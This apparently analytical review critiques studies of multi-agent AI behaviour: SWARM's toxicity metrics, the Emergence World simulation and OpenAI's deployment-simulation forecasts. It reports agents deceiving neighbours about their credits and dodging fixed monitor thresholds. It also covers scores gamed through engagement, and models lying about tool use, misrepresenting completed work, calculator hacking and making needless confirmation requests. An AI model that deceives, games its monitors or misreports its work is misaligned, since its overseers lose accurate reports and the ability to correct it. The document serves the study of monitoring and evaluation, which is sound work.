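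All the metrics built on soft labels also depend on the choice of $k$. With $k = 4$ instead of 2, the toxicity of the same four accepted interactions falls from 0.265 to 0.138. The SWARM project website describes toxicity above 0.3 as meaning "serious problems", but the paper's baseline, in which three of the five agents are honest, has a toxicity of 0.300. Toxicity is useful for comparing runs that share a set-up, but I would not treat 0.3 as a meaningful threshold.

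### Does strict governance cost welfare for nothing?

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios, each with 5 to 10 agents, for 20 epochs of 15 steps, and repeated each with five random seeds. The scenarios differ in their mix of agents and in their governance, meaning the rules that tax, audit or suspend agents. The paper's headline finding is that strict governance cuts welfare, the total payoff to the agents, by 40% without improving safety. It rests on a comparison of these two scenarios:

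| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial |
| Gain if beneficial / loss if harmful | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| Harm to others | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight of reputation in payoffs | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Transaction tax | none | 10% |
| Circuit-breaker threshold | none | 0.35 |
| Chance of an audit | none | 25% |
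| Reputation kept each epoch | 100% | 85% |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Welfare | 181.38 | 108.50 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of governance, because the agents and payoffs also change. The strict scenario has an extra opportunist and an adversary, which tries to do as much harm as possible. Without rules, this scenario would probably be more toxic than the baseline, so the rules may have reduced toxicity even if the two scenarios are equally toxic.

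A fair test would run the same seven agents, with the same payoffs, with the rules on and off. The paper doesn't report that run, but it comes close with a series of sweeps that change one rule at a time and leave the rest of the strict scenario alone. The most informative sweep varies the circuit breaker, which freezes an agent for a while once its running toxicity exceeds a threshold:

| Threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
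|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 are identical to the last digit, so the breaker probably never fired on toxicity at either setting. With the agents held fixed, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 lowers toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%.

At a threshold of 0.20, toxicity is the highest in the table and welfare has collapsed. The paper says that such low thresholds bring minimal toxicity gains, but its own figures show that toxicity got worse. The threshold probably freezes honest agents too, since their average soft label is 0.742, which is a toxicity of 0.258. The best setting, 0.35, lies just above that average toxicity. However, it is only the best of five settings for one particular set of scripted agents, and nobody tested 0.30 or 0.40.

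The other sweeps give the headline finding more support, since most of the rules in this simulation lowered welfare without reducing toxicity. Raising the transaction tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. Auditing half of all interactions instead of none changed toxicity by about 0.001. Letting agents keep their full reputation from one epoch to the next gave lower toxicity and higher welfare than any rate of decay.

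A tax or an audit can't deter scripted agents, because it changes an honest or opportunistic script's payoff but not its behavior. The clearest example is the sweep over $\rho$, the share of the expected harm to others that each party has to pay for. Toxicity was exactly 0.3150 at all six values of $\rho$, while welfare fell linearly from +262 to −67. Aiersilan and Savitt explain that $\rho$ enters the payoffs as a cost and doesn't change the quality of interactions. The constant toxicity therefore results from how the simulation was programmed and isn't evidence of how agents respond to such charges. In a companion experiment where the acceptance threshold adapted, toxicity fell by 34%.

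The negative welfare figure also depends on how harm is counted. Welfare includes harm to others only through $\rho$, with each of the two parties losing $\rho$ times the harm. If the sweep gave both parties the same $\rho$, then $\rho = 0.5$ counts the harm once, with welfare at +97, and $\rho = 1$ counts it twice. The same accounting produces the project's "purity paradox", in which populations with only 20% honest agents have 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. The website calls this a measurement artefact that disappears once $\rho$ reaches 0.5.

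### Agents that pass the test and still get worse

An agent can adapt its behaviour to stay just within a fixed cut-off. One SWARM scenario includes three "threshold dancers", scripts programmed with the circuit breaker's threshold and designed to avoid tripping it by a small margin. The other agents are two honest ones and three cautious ones that copy their partners' behaviour. Toxicity was 0.353, against 0.300 in the baseline, and welfare was 354.80, the highest of the seven scenarios. The scenario failed the paper's success criteria with every seed.

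The paper presents this as evidence that agents exploit fixed thresholds, and describes the dancers as operating just below a freeze threshold at a toxicity of about 0.35. However, the breaker in this scenario was set at 0.80. An interaction reaches that toxicity only if its proxy score is below about −0.69, and even interaction F, with a toxicity of 0.70, would not qualify. A threshold this high would miss a careless agent as easily as one that was deliberately evading it. The 0.353 figure is an average over the whole population, so individual agents could be much worse.

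In a companion study, a simulated self-optimizing agent cut its interaction costs by 98% over 20 epochs and 579 interactions. It moved through three phases, labelled Farming, Drifting and Degraded, and passed every pass/fail test throughout, including those for acceptance rate and benchmark pass rate. Four continuous metrics independently detected the decline: the trend in toxicity, the quality gap, the variance of quality and the shift in its distribution.

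Part of this advantage comes from watching a number over time, and an operator could get some of it by tracking raw benchmark scores instead of pass/fail results. The agent was also not trying to manipulate the continuous metrics. An agent that made no progress but kept its partners happy, as in interaction D, could hold a soft label of 0.77 indefinitely.

Aiersilan and Savitt report a case in which the proxy failed, from small tests with language models. Claude models told to be safe scored marginally higher on toxicity because the scoring rule counted their cautious, watchful language as a lack of cooperation. In other tests, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made eight times as many proposals as the scripted agents and earned nearly identical payoffs. This result shows that the software can score language-model agents, but it is little evidence of whether the scores are right.

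### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools. Each agent has a role, a persistent memory and a few credits, which it needs to recharge its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can talk, trade, publish and vote on new rules, and the town receives real weather and news.

The main study ran five worlds for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each powered every agent in one world, and the fifth world mixed all four. These were mostly the vendors' cheaper models. Roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every world. The researchers scored each world on eleven indicators, including survival, crime, voting, inequality and deception.

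The crime counts below are the ones the team gave to IFLScience, and the deceptions are those that the researchers confirmed:

| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

These numbers come from a stress test. The designers gave the town dedicated tools for punching, stealing and arson to create moral dilemmas. The instructions mention physical dominance as a way to gain influence, but also state that violence is a crime. One role, the "conflict mediator", has orders to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontation.

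The totals are also easy to misread because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but the Grok world died out after about four days, and both groups committed about 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but their world lasted just seven days because they neglected their own survival (Fortune, 2026). In the mixed world, the crime count rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests saturation or some emerging restraint, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died, as the team told IFLScience.

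Approval rates can also mislead. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and approved 98% of the time, which the paper places in its "rubber-stamp" band. But a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had voted for it, and the average was just under six votes per proposal. If voting usually stopped at that point, agents who would have objected may never have voted, so the 98% probably overstates the agreement.

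The deception indicator is the most useful part of the study for anyone designing a monitor. A language model classified all 70,489 logged actions and flagged 81 as deceptive. The researchers then checked the flags against the record of credits and the other logs. They confirmed 39, found that 14 were not deception, and could not settle 17. The other 11 came from declared experiments in the Claude world, in which agents spread false claims to measure the response. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of a theft or a fire that the classifier flagged as fabrications.

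Claude's world had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the record showed it still had some. A monitor that counted only crimes would have given this world a perfect score. However, the deception count exaggerates the difference between worlds, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five. Claude's 29 flags came from about six episodes.

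### The same model in different company

Akkil and colleagues draw their most striking conclusion from the mixed world. They compare the share of each model's actions that broke the explicit rules there with the share in the world where every agent ran on that model:

| Model | Uniform world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
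| Claude | 0.0% | 0.04% |

They call this "normative drift" and argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. If so, testing a model alone, or only among copies of itself, would not show how it behaves among other companies' models.

The increase for Claude is weak evidence. All three of its violations in the mixed world came from one agent, Kade, on Day 10, after a Gemini agent had burned down its home. Kade took 4,122 actions in that world and 1,826 in the uniform world, where it committed no violations. At the mixed-world rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average, and none about a quarter of the time by chance alone. The episode does show that a Claude agent can retaliate when provoked, which a simulation without provocation could not have shown.

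Grok's drop is much larger, and chance is a less plausible explanation. But the mixed world changed Grok's roles as well as its neighbours. In the uniform world Grok filled all ten roles, including the conflict mediator, which traded punches with another agent early on the first day. In the mixed world it filled only three, and a Gemini agent was the conflict mediator. Akkil and colleagues reply that violations depend on the model and not the role, since the risk researcher broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when Grok played it and 0.07% when Claude did. But the neighbours also differed in that comparison, because the Grok agent lived in the uniform world and the Claude agent in the mixed one.

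The counts are also inconsistent. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations in the mixed world, but the team's public figure is 352. The breakdown lists 28 arsons for the most destructive agent, while an appendix lists 56. The published figures come from one run per world. The researchers ran each configuration several times and report that the broad pattern held but the numbers varied. They present their observations as illustrations, not causal claims.

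They also suggest that the first week of a run may be enough to predict how it ends, which would help an operator. Five worlds are too few to establish this, and two of them ended within that week. A stronger test of both ideas would keep one agent's model and role fixed, change only its neighbours, and repeat the run often enough to see how much the results vary by chance.

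## Why a simulation metric misreads live traffic

An operator running the marketplace imagined earlier, where buying agents deal with selling agents, could compute SWARM's metrics on live deals. The logs contain most of the signals, and the formulas would return a toxicity rate and a quality gap. But the formulas also need things that a simulator supplies and a marketplace does not, such as the outcome of a deal that nobody made. (The marketplace figures below are all invented.)

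### A scale that cannot reach zero

Soft labels have a floor and a ceiling because the proxy score can't go below −1 or above 1. With $k = 2$, the limits are

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} = 0.119, \qquad p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} = 0.881.$$

Toxicity therefore can't fall below 0.119, even if every deal goes perfectly.

Toxicity depends partly on $k$, a software setting that carries no information about the deals. The earlier comparison of two values showed that the toxicity of the same deals changes with $k$, so an alarm threshold of 0.3 is not a 30% limit on harmful deals. When $k$ is below about 0.85, the minimum toxicity exceeds 0.3, and the alarm would sound even in a perfect market.

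The metric also depends on how its signals are weighted. Aiersilan and Savitt report that honest agents have an average soft label of 0.742 under the default weights, 0.681 when all four signals count equally, and 0.865 when task progress carries 80% of the weight. These correspond to toxicities of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.14, so under equal weights a market of typical honest agents would set off the alarm. They point out that honest agents still rank above adversarial ones whatever the weights. That helps when comparing two agents, but the alarm depends on the toxicity value itself, which changes with the weights.

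Averaging also hides rare failures. When a deal goes from perfect to as bad as possible, its toxicity rises by 0.76. If such failures rose from 12 to 1,200 per million deals, average toxicity would rise by only about 0.0009. In SWARM's strict-governance scenario, the standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.01, so this hundredfold increase would be indistinguishable from noise.

If toxicity stays well above zero in weeks when auditors find almost nothing wrong, the metric may have a scale problem. Until the operator has calibrated the labels, she should compare the metric only with its own past values, keep $k$ and the weights fixed, and count rare, severe failures separately.

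### Checking the labels against audited deals

A proxy score of 0.5 gives a soft label of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, so a group of such deals has a toxicity of 0.27. Suppose reviewers audit 200 of them, chosen at random, and find that 120 were beneficial. The true toxicity is then about 0.40, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points, which is too small to explain the 13-point difference.

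Running more simulations would not expose this error, because SWARM computes harm and payoffs from the soft label itself. The simulator has no independent outcome to check the label against.

The operator can use an audit to replace the mapping. This one covers 500 accepted deals, grouped by proxy score:

| Proxy score | Soft label from the formula | Beneficial / audited | Observed share | Refitted label |
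|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 20 / 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 50 / 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 120 / 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 66 / 100 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 27 / 50 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Changing $k$ to 0.81 would correct the middle row, but the formula always gives 0.5 at a proxy score of zero, where the audit found 0.40. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower label. It works from the lowest score to the highest and keeps each observed share as long as the shares rise. When a share falls, as in the last row, it merges that group with the one before it and gives both the combined share, here 93 out of 150, or 0.62. If the 500 deals are a random sample of all accepted deals, toxicity is 0.28 by the formula and 0.43 by the audit.

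The operator should investigate that fall before smoothing it away. If the highest-scoring deals turn out worse than those scored just below them, some agents may be inflating the signals.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used the same method on three language models that graded medical diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts did. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic regression for each model and each of four scores, using 330 expert evaluations. Agreement between the models improved significantly, but the correction raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores fell in a narrower range. An alarm threshold set on the old scores would therefore need to be reset after a refit.

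A mapping that fits one group of agents may not fit another. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose auditing a small sample in each new setting or period and averaging the difference between the audited outcome and the refitted label. If the average is clearly different from zero, the operator either refits the mapping or stops quoting absolute levels. In their experiment with 4,961 chatbot prompts and five systems, the mapping carried over to three variants of the original system but failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose outcomes averaged 0.31 below the predictions.

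The experiment also shows that precise-looking numbers can mislead. Over 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals computed from raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With only 5% of responses audited, the calibration accounted for about 90% of the remaining uncertainty, so auditing more responses would have reduced it far more than collecting more traffic. However, the "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap score can recover a stronger model's labels, which may differ from a person's.

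Human audits have a related problem, because reviewers can change their minds about what counts as beneficial. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes production settings where experts judge success by standards that change over time. About a quarter of the 27 AI product companies in its survey had no explicit evaluation criteria. Without a written definition of "beneficial", the operator can't tell whether an audit result changed because of the agents or the reviewers.

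### The outcomes of rejected deals

In a live marketplace, half the data needed to calculate the quality gap is missing, because rejected deals have no outcomes. Aiersilan and Savitt also acknowledge that their acceptance rules are simpler than those of real platforms.

Statisticians call the missing outcomes the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a microlending company he once advised, which wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but not when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made.

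Medicine has the same problem, called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when only selected patients receive the definitive test.

An operator who knows nothing about the rejected deals can still put bounds on the quality gap, which is the share of accepted deals that are beneficial minus the same share for rejected deals. If 60% of accepted deals are beneficial and anywhere from 0 to 100% of rejected ones could be, the gap lies between −0.40 and +0.60, so she can't tell whether the buyers are choosing well or badly.

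An operator can try to estimate how rejected deals would have turned out by using accepted deals with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate only under two assumptions. The first is that, among deals with the same record, acceptance does not depend on how the deal would have turned out. This fails if a buyer acts on something missing from the log. The second is that every kind of deal has some chance of acceptance. This fails if buyers reject a whole class of offers, because there are no accepted deals of that class to compare. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything relevant. Before trusting an estimated quality gap, the operator should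 look for classes of offers with no acceptances.

Random acceptance satisfies both assumptions by design, at least for the deals it covers. Suppose the buyers reject 10,000 offers a week, of which 8,000 could be reversed at little cost. The operator makes them accept 200 of the 8,000 at random, and 90 of those (45%) turn out to be beneficial. The other 2,000 rejected offers could be anything from all bad to all beneficial, so the beneficial share of all rejected offers lies between 36% and 56%, and the quality gap between +0.04 and +0.24. Sampling error could still push the lower end of the gap slightly below zero, but the range is much narrower than before. The method also makes the buyers accept 110 bad deals they would otherwise have avoided, so it is unsuitable for irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

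For those, the operator can run the rejected action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. This works best when the outcome depends mainly on software, as with a rejected code change, and poorly when the outcome depends on whether another company's agent would have kept a promise. Expert judgement can also partly substitute for the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological patients, uses ordinary metrics for patients whose outcomes are certain and expert guesses for the others. Because the guesses are imperfect, it seems wise to report them separately from observed outcomes.

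An operator who only wants to compare two acceptance rules may not need the missing outcomes. If she randomly assigns incoming offers to a strict rule and a lenient one, both rules face the same mix on average. If the lenient rule then accepts 30 more bad deals, the strict rule must have rejected about 30 more. D'Amour explains that this reasoning assumes a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. That assumption is doubtful in a marketplace, where a seller who loses one deal may offer worse goods to the next buyer. It may therefore be better to assign whole separate groups of agents to each rule.

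### Replaying a decision

Incoherence and illusion delta depend on replays, which are easy in SWARM because a fixed random seed reproduces a run exactly. In a live market, the price may have changed by the second attempt, the seller may remember the first, and another buyer may have taken the stock.

Such changes can look like instability in the agent. Suppose a buyer accepts every offer below 100 dollars and rejects the rest. If the price crosses 100 dollars in three of ten replays, the decision changes in those three, a variance of 0.21, even though the buyer followed the same rule every time. An operator can check for this by comparing replays made after different delays. Disagreement that grows with the delay probably comes from the changing market.

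One remedy is to save everything the agent knew just before the decision, including its memory, then ask it to decide again without carrying out the decision. This works reasonably well for one step. Over several steps, the replay may call a tool that the original run did not. The log contains no result for that call, so one has to be invented, and everything after that point depends on it.

Incoherence also divides the variance by the expected error, so the operator has to know the correct decision. A rejected deal has no outcome to show whether rejecting it was correct. On live traffic, it is more honest to report how often replays disagree and leave out the ratio. SWARM's documentation has a separate guide to the caveats of applying incoherence results to deployment.

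### Agents of an unknown type

SWARM's scenarios draw their agents from a fixed list of known types. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that real systems contain a changing mix of unknown types and unseen behaviours. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), organisations' agents will increasingly deal with counterparties "both known and unknown", and some of the resulting failures are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

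An unfamiliar agent can break the link between the signals and the outcome. A terse but competent seller might score 0.8 for progress, with no reworks, rejections or misuse flags, but −1 for engagement because its curt replies put buyers off. Its proxy score would be

$$0.4(0.8) + 0.2(1) + 0.2(1) + 0.2(-1) = 0.52,$$

which is lower than the 0.60 of interaction D in the earlier table, in which the agent made no progress but kept its partner happy. A monitor built on these scores would prefer the useless agent.

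In SWARM's own tests, language models have already behaved differently from the scripted agents. In a market with deceptive traders, GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible deals, which Aiersilan and Savitt interpret as rational caution. The toxicity rate is then an average over only about seven accepted deals, and one very bad deal can raise it by 0.11.

In another test, Claude models received adversarial instructions over 54 episodes. None of 19 statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Aiersilan and Savitt describe this as evidence of robustness, but they say limited budgets kept the samples small and reduced the statistical power of the language-model tests, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

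Live agents aren't labeled, but an operator can look for combinations of signals that none of the simulated types produced, such as high progress with very low engagement. She can also audit new counterparties more heavily and report their results separately until she has enough audited deals to check whether the mapping fits these counterparties.

### Agents and operators who aim at the metric

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it. In SWARM's proxy score, raising engagement from 0 to 1 adds 0.20, as much as raising task progress by 0.5. A first rework subtracts 0.28, as much as losing 0.7 of task progress. An agent rewarded for its score would therefore gain a lot by pleasing its partner, and even more by recording a correction as a new task. Training or selection on the score could favour these habits even if the agent had no intention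 to deceive.

Operators can also distort the metric. Toxicity covers only accepted deals, so a manager judged on it could reject anything doubtful and ignore the lost business. In SWARM's "adversarial red team" scenario, trading stopped in the later epochs, yet toxicity was 0.308, almost the same as the baseline's 0.300. Showing the number of accepted deals beside the toxicity rate would make the drop in trading easy to see.

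The simulations show little about how quickly a metric would deteriorate under this pressure, because most of the scripted agents can't change strategy. One adversarial script reacts to a freeze by behaving well until its score recovers, but someone had to write that reaction in advance.

Under the continuous metrics that Aiersilan and Savitt recommend, an agent is no longer safe just inside a pass/fail threshold, but it also has a reason to keep raising its score at every level. Landesberg and Narayan note that a change can improve a score that correlates with the real outcome and still make the outcome worse.

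The clearest warning sign is a monitoring score that improves while audited outcomes stay flat or get worse. To keep that comparison meaningful, the operator should randomly choose which deals to audit and base the audits on evidence that the agents can't edit. She should also avoid using the score to reward agents or the staff who run them.

### Sorting the mismatches

The four-part scheme of Liu and colleagues offers a way to organise these problems. They devised it for the performance of agents, so extending it to a monitor's metrics, as in the last column, takes some interpretation:

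| What differs | Examples for agents | Related problems for a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | typos, other languages, noisy speech transcripts | signals that mean something different for an unfamiliar agent |
| Action | overlapping tools, tools with the same name | deals that nobody accepted |
| Transition (how the environment responds) | timeouts, partial failures | replays from a changed state, agents that adapt |
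| Reward (what counts as success) | costs and delays that the test ignores | poor calibration, gaming the score |

Defining the sim-to-real gap as a metric's simulated value minus its live value assumes that the metric is accurate in both settings. If toxicity is measured at 0.27 in both the simulator and the live market, the gap is zero, even if an audit puts the market's true figure at 0.40.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each kind of mismatch reduces an agent's accuracy. It added 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented failure, to 199 single-turn tool-use tasks. Across 21 models, mostly open ones with up to 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points for observation disturbances, 10 to 20 for action, about 30 for transition and about 40 for reward. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The "reward" disturbances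 were misleading tool names and descriptions, including notes about price or speed. The scoring rule itself didn't change, so the 40-point drop doesn't show how much damage a badly calibrated metric would do.

These figures come from a stress test, so they don't measure accuracy losses in live traffic. In the transition tests, the agent's first tool call always failed. If 2% of live tasks began with such a failure and the same 30-point drop applied to them, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points.

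The small effect for observation also depends on the researchers' choice to vary typos and paraphrases. Liu and colleagues cite a study of tool use in several languages, in which changing the request from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool but filled in its fields in the user's language when the software expected English.

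A monitor could easily misclassify such failures as misconduct. Zhou and colleagues found that in 808 failed transition tests, one small model made a wrong tool call in 53% and replied without making another call in the other 47%. SWARM's formula would probably count either response as less progress or more rework, so toxicity would rise during an ordinary network fault. An operator who plots toxicity beside the tool error rate has a good chance of noticing the error.

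Robotics engineers deal with mismatches partly through domain randomisation, varying the simulated conditions widely during training. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on a model with 3 billion parameters, its accuracy loss under transition disturbances shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the training included no failed tool calls. An operator could test a metric in a similar way, by running simulated agents with fixed policies under different timeout rates, languages and missing signals, and recording how much toxicity changes. If those conditions alone can push toxicity past the alarm threshold, an alert on live traffic may have nothing to do with the agents.

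## Forecasting live misbehaviour rates by replaying real conversations

Running simulated agents under many conditions shows how far a metric can move, but not how often each condition arises in live traffic. The tester would still have to guess the weights $w_i$ in the earlier formula for a live rate, $r = \sum_i w_i f_i$. Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, takes the weights from real conversations with the previous model.

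### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate while users are still talking to GPT-5.2. It first draws user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each message, it keeps only the conversation up to and including that message. This opening, called a prefix, may include several earlier replies from GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting that resembles the live product. The paper calls this combination 5.4 → 5.2, with the replying model before the arrow and the source of the conversation after it.

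In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Any important new kinds are added to the list of tracked categories.

The researchers then freeze a grader for each category. Each grader is a prompt telling a language model what to look for, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast for that category.

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the model. They check whether the audit missed an important new behaviour, whether each behaviour's rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast was to the observed rate.

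The same grader produces the forecast and the result, so its mistakes affect both. If it missed half the cases in both settings, the forecast could match the result perfectly while the true rate was twice as high. A good match therefore shows only that the simulation can predict the grader's output. Checking whether that output is right requires a comparison with human labels.

### How accurate the forecasts were

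The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Its 20 categories are 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies and could read the chain of thought when checking for misalignment. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the GPT-5.4 forecast is the main test.

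A developer deciding whether to release a model may mostly want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The headline result covers disallowed content across three model changes, and counts only cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set.

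Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored 0.0% on the test, so it could not predict any change. Without extremism, deployment simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller difference. In the 14 cases where the live rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, while random guessing would be right 7 times on average. Developers don't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the 92% overstates how much they can trust any one prediction.

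The forecast rates also look accurate at first. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and live rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that.

However, almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation here, because live rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 replies and common misbehaviours tend to stay common. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for a naive forecast that every GPT-5.2 rate will stay the same. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

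The two forecasts do differ in individual categories. These rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
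| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose.

To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the live result would be if the forecast were true. If graders flag $K$ of $N$ live replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the score is

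$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. By this score, deployment simulation beat the naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. It won 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and only 3 of the other 9. Common categories have the most influence on the average. Without fabricated facts the simulation would have come out ahead, and without lying about tools it would have lost by much more.

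OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly before seeing the results. The paper gives a more complicated history. The team filed its forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. It later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured deployment simulation. The p-values below give the probability of an advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good:

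| Version of the forecasts | Against the naive forecast | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues also say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

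They suspect that the simulation has a fixed bias, which does the most damage where rates barely change. A developer can look for such a bias before release by simulating the current model, whose live rates she already knows. For harassment, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6, against a live rate of 56.0. If GPT-5.4 had the same shortfall, its forecast would become

$$36.5 \times \frac{56.0}{37.6} = 54.4,$$

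which is much closer to the live 63.4. Of the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, this correction improves four forecasts, worsens three and leaves two almost unchanged. It would need testing on later releases before anyone relied on it.

### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. According to an earlier OpenAI post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour.

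The automated audit would have found this behaviour before release, even though the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5, which did not behave this way. This is the best evidence that replay can reveal new problems as well as count known ones. But it is only one case, which the researchers found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. The audit of live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour.

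For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because users of the new model hold different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic (5.4 → 5.4). Written as ratios, the decomposition is

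$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)},$$

where $r(5.4)$ is the live rate. In the first fraction on the right, the model and the traffic are the same, so any difference comes from the environment. In the second, only the source of the prefixes changes. The two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replies came from a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, and say they have since fixed this. That explanation is plausible because calculator hacking depends on a browser tool,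 but the published results do not include a forecast that tests the fix.

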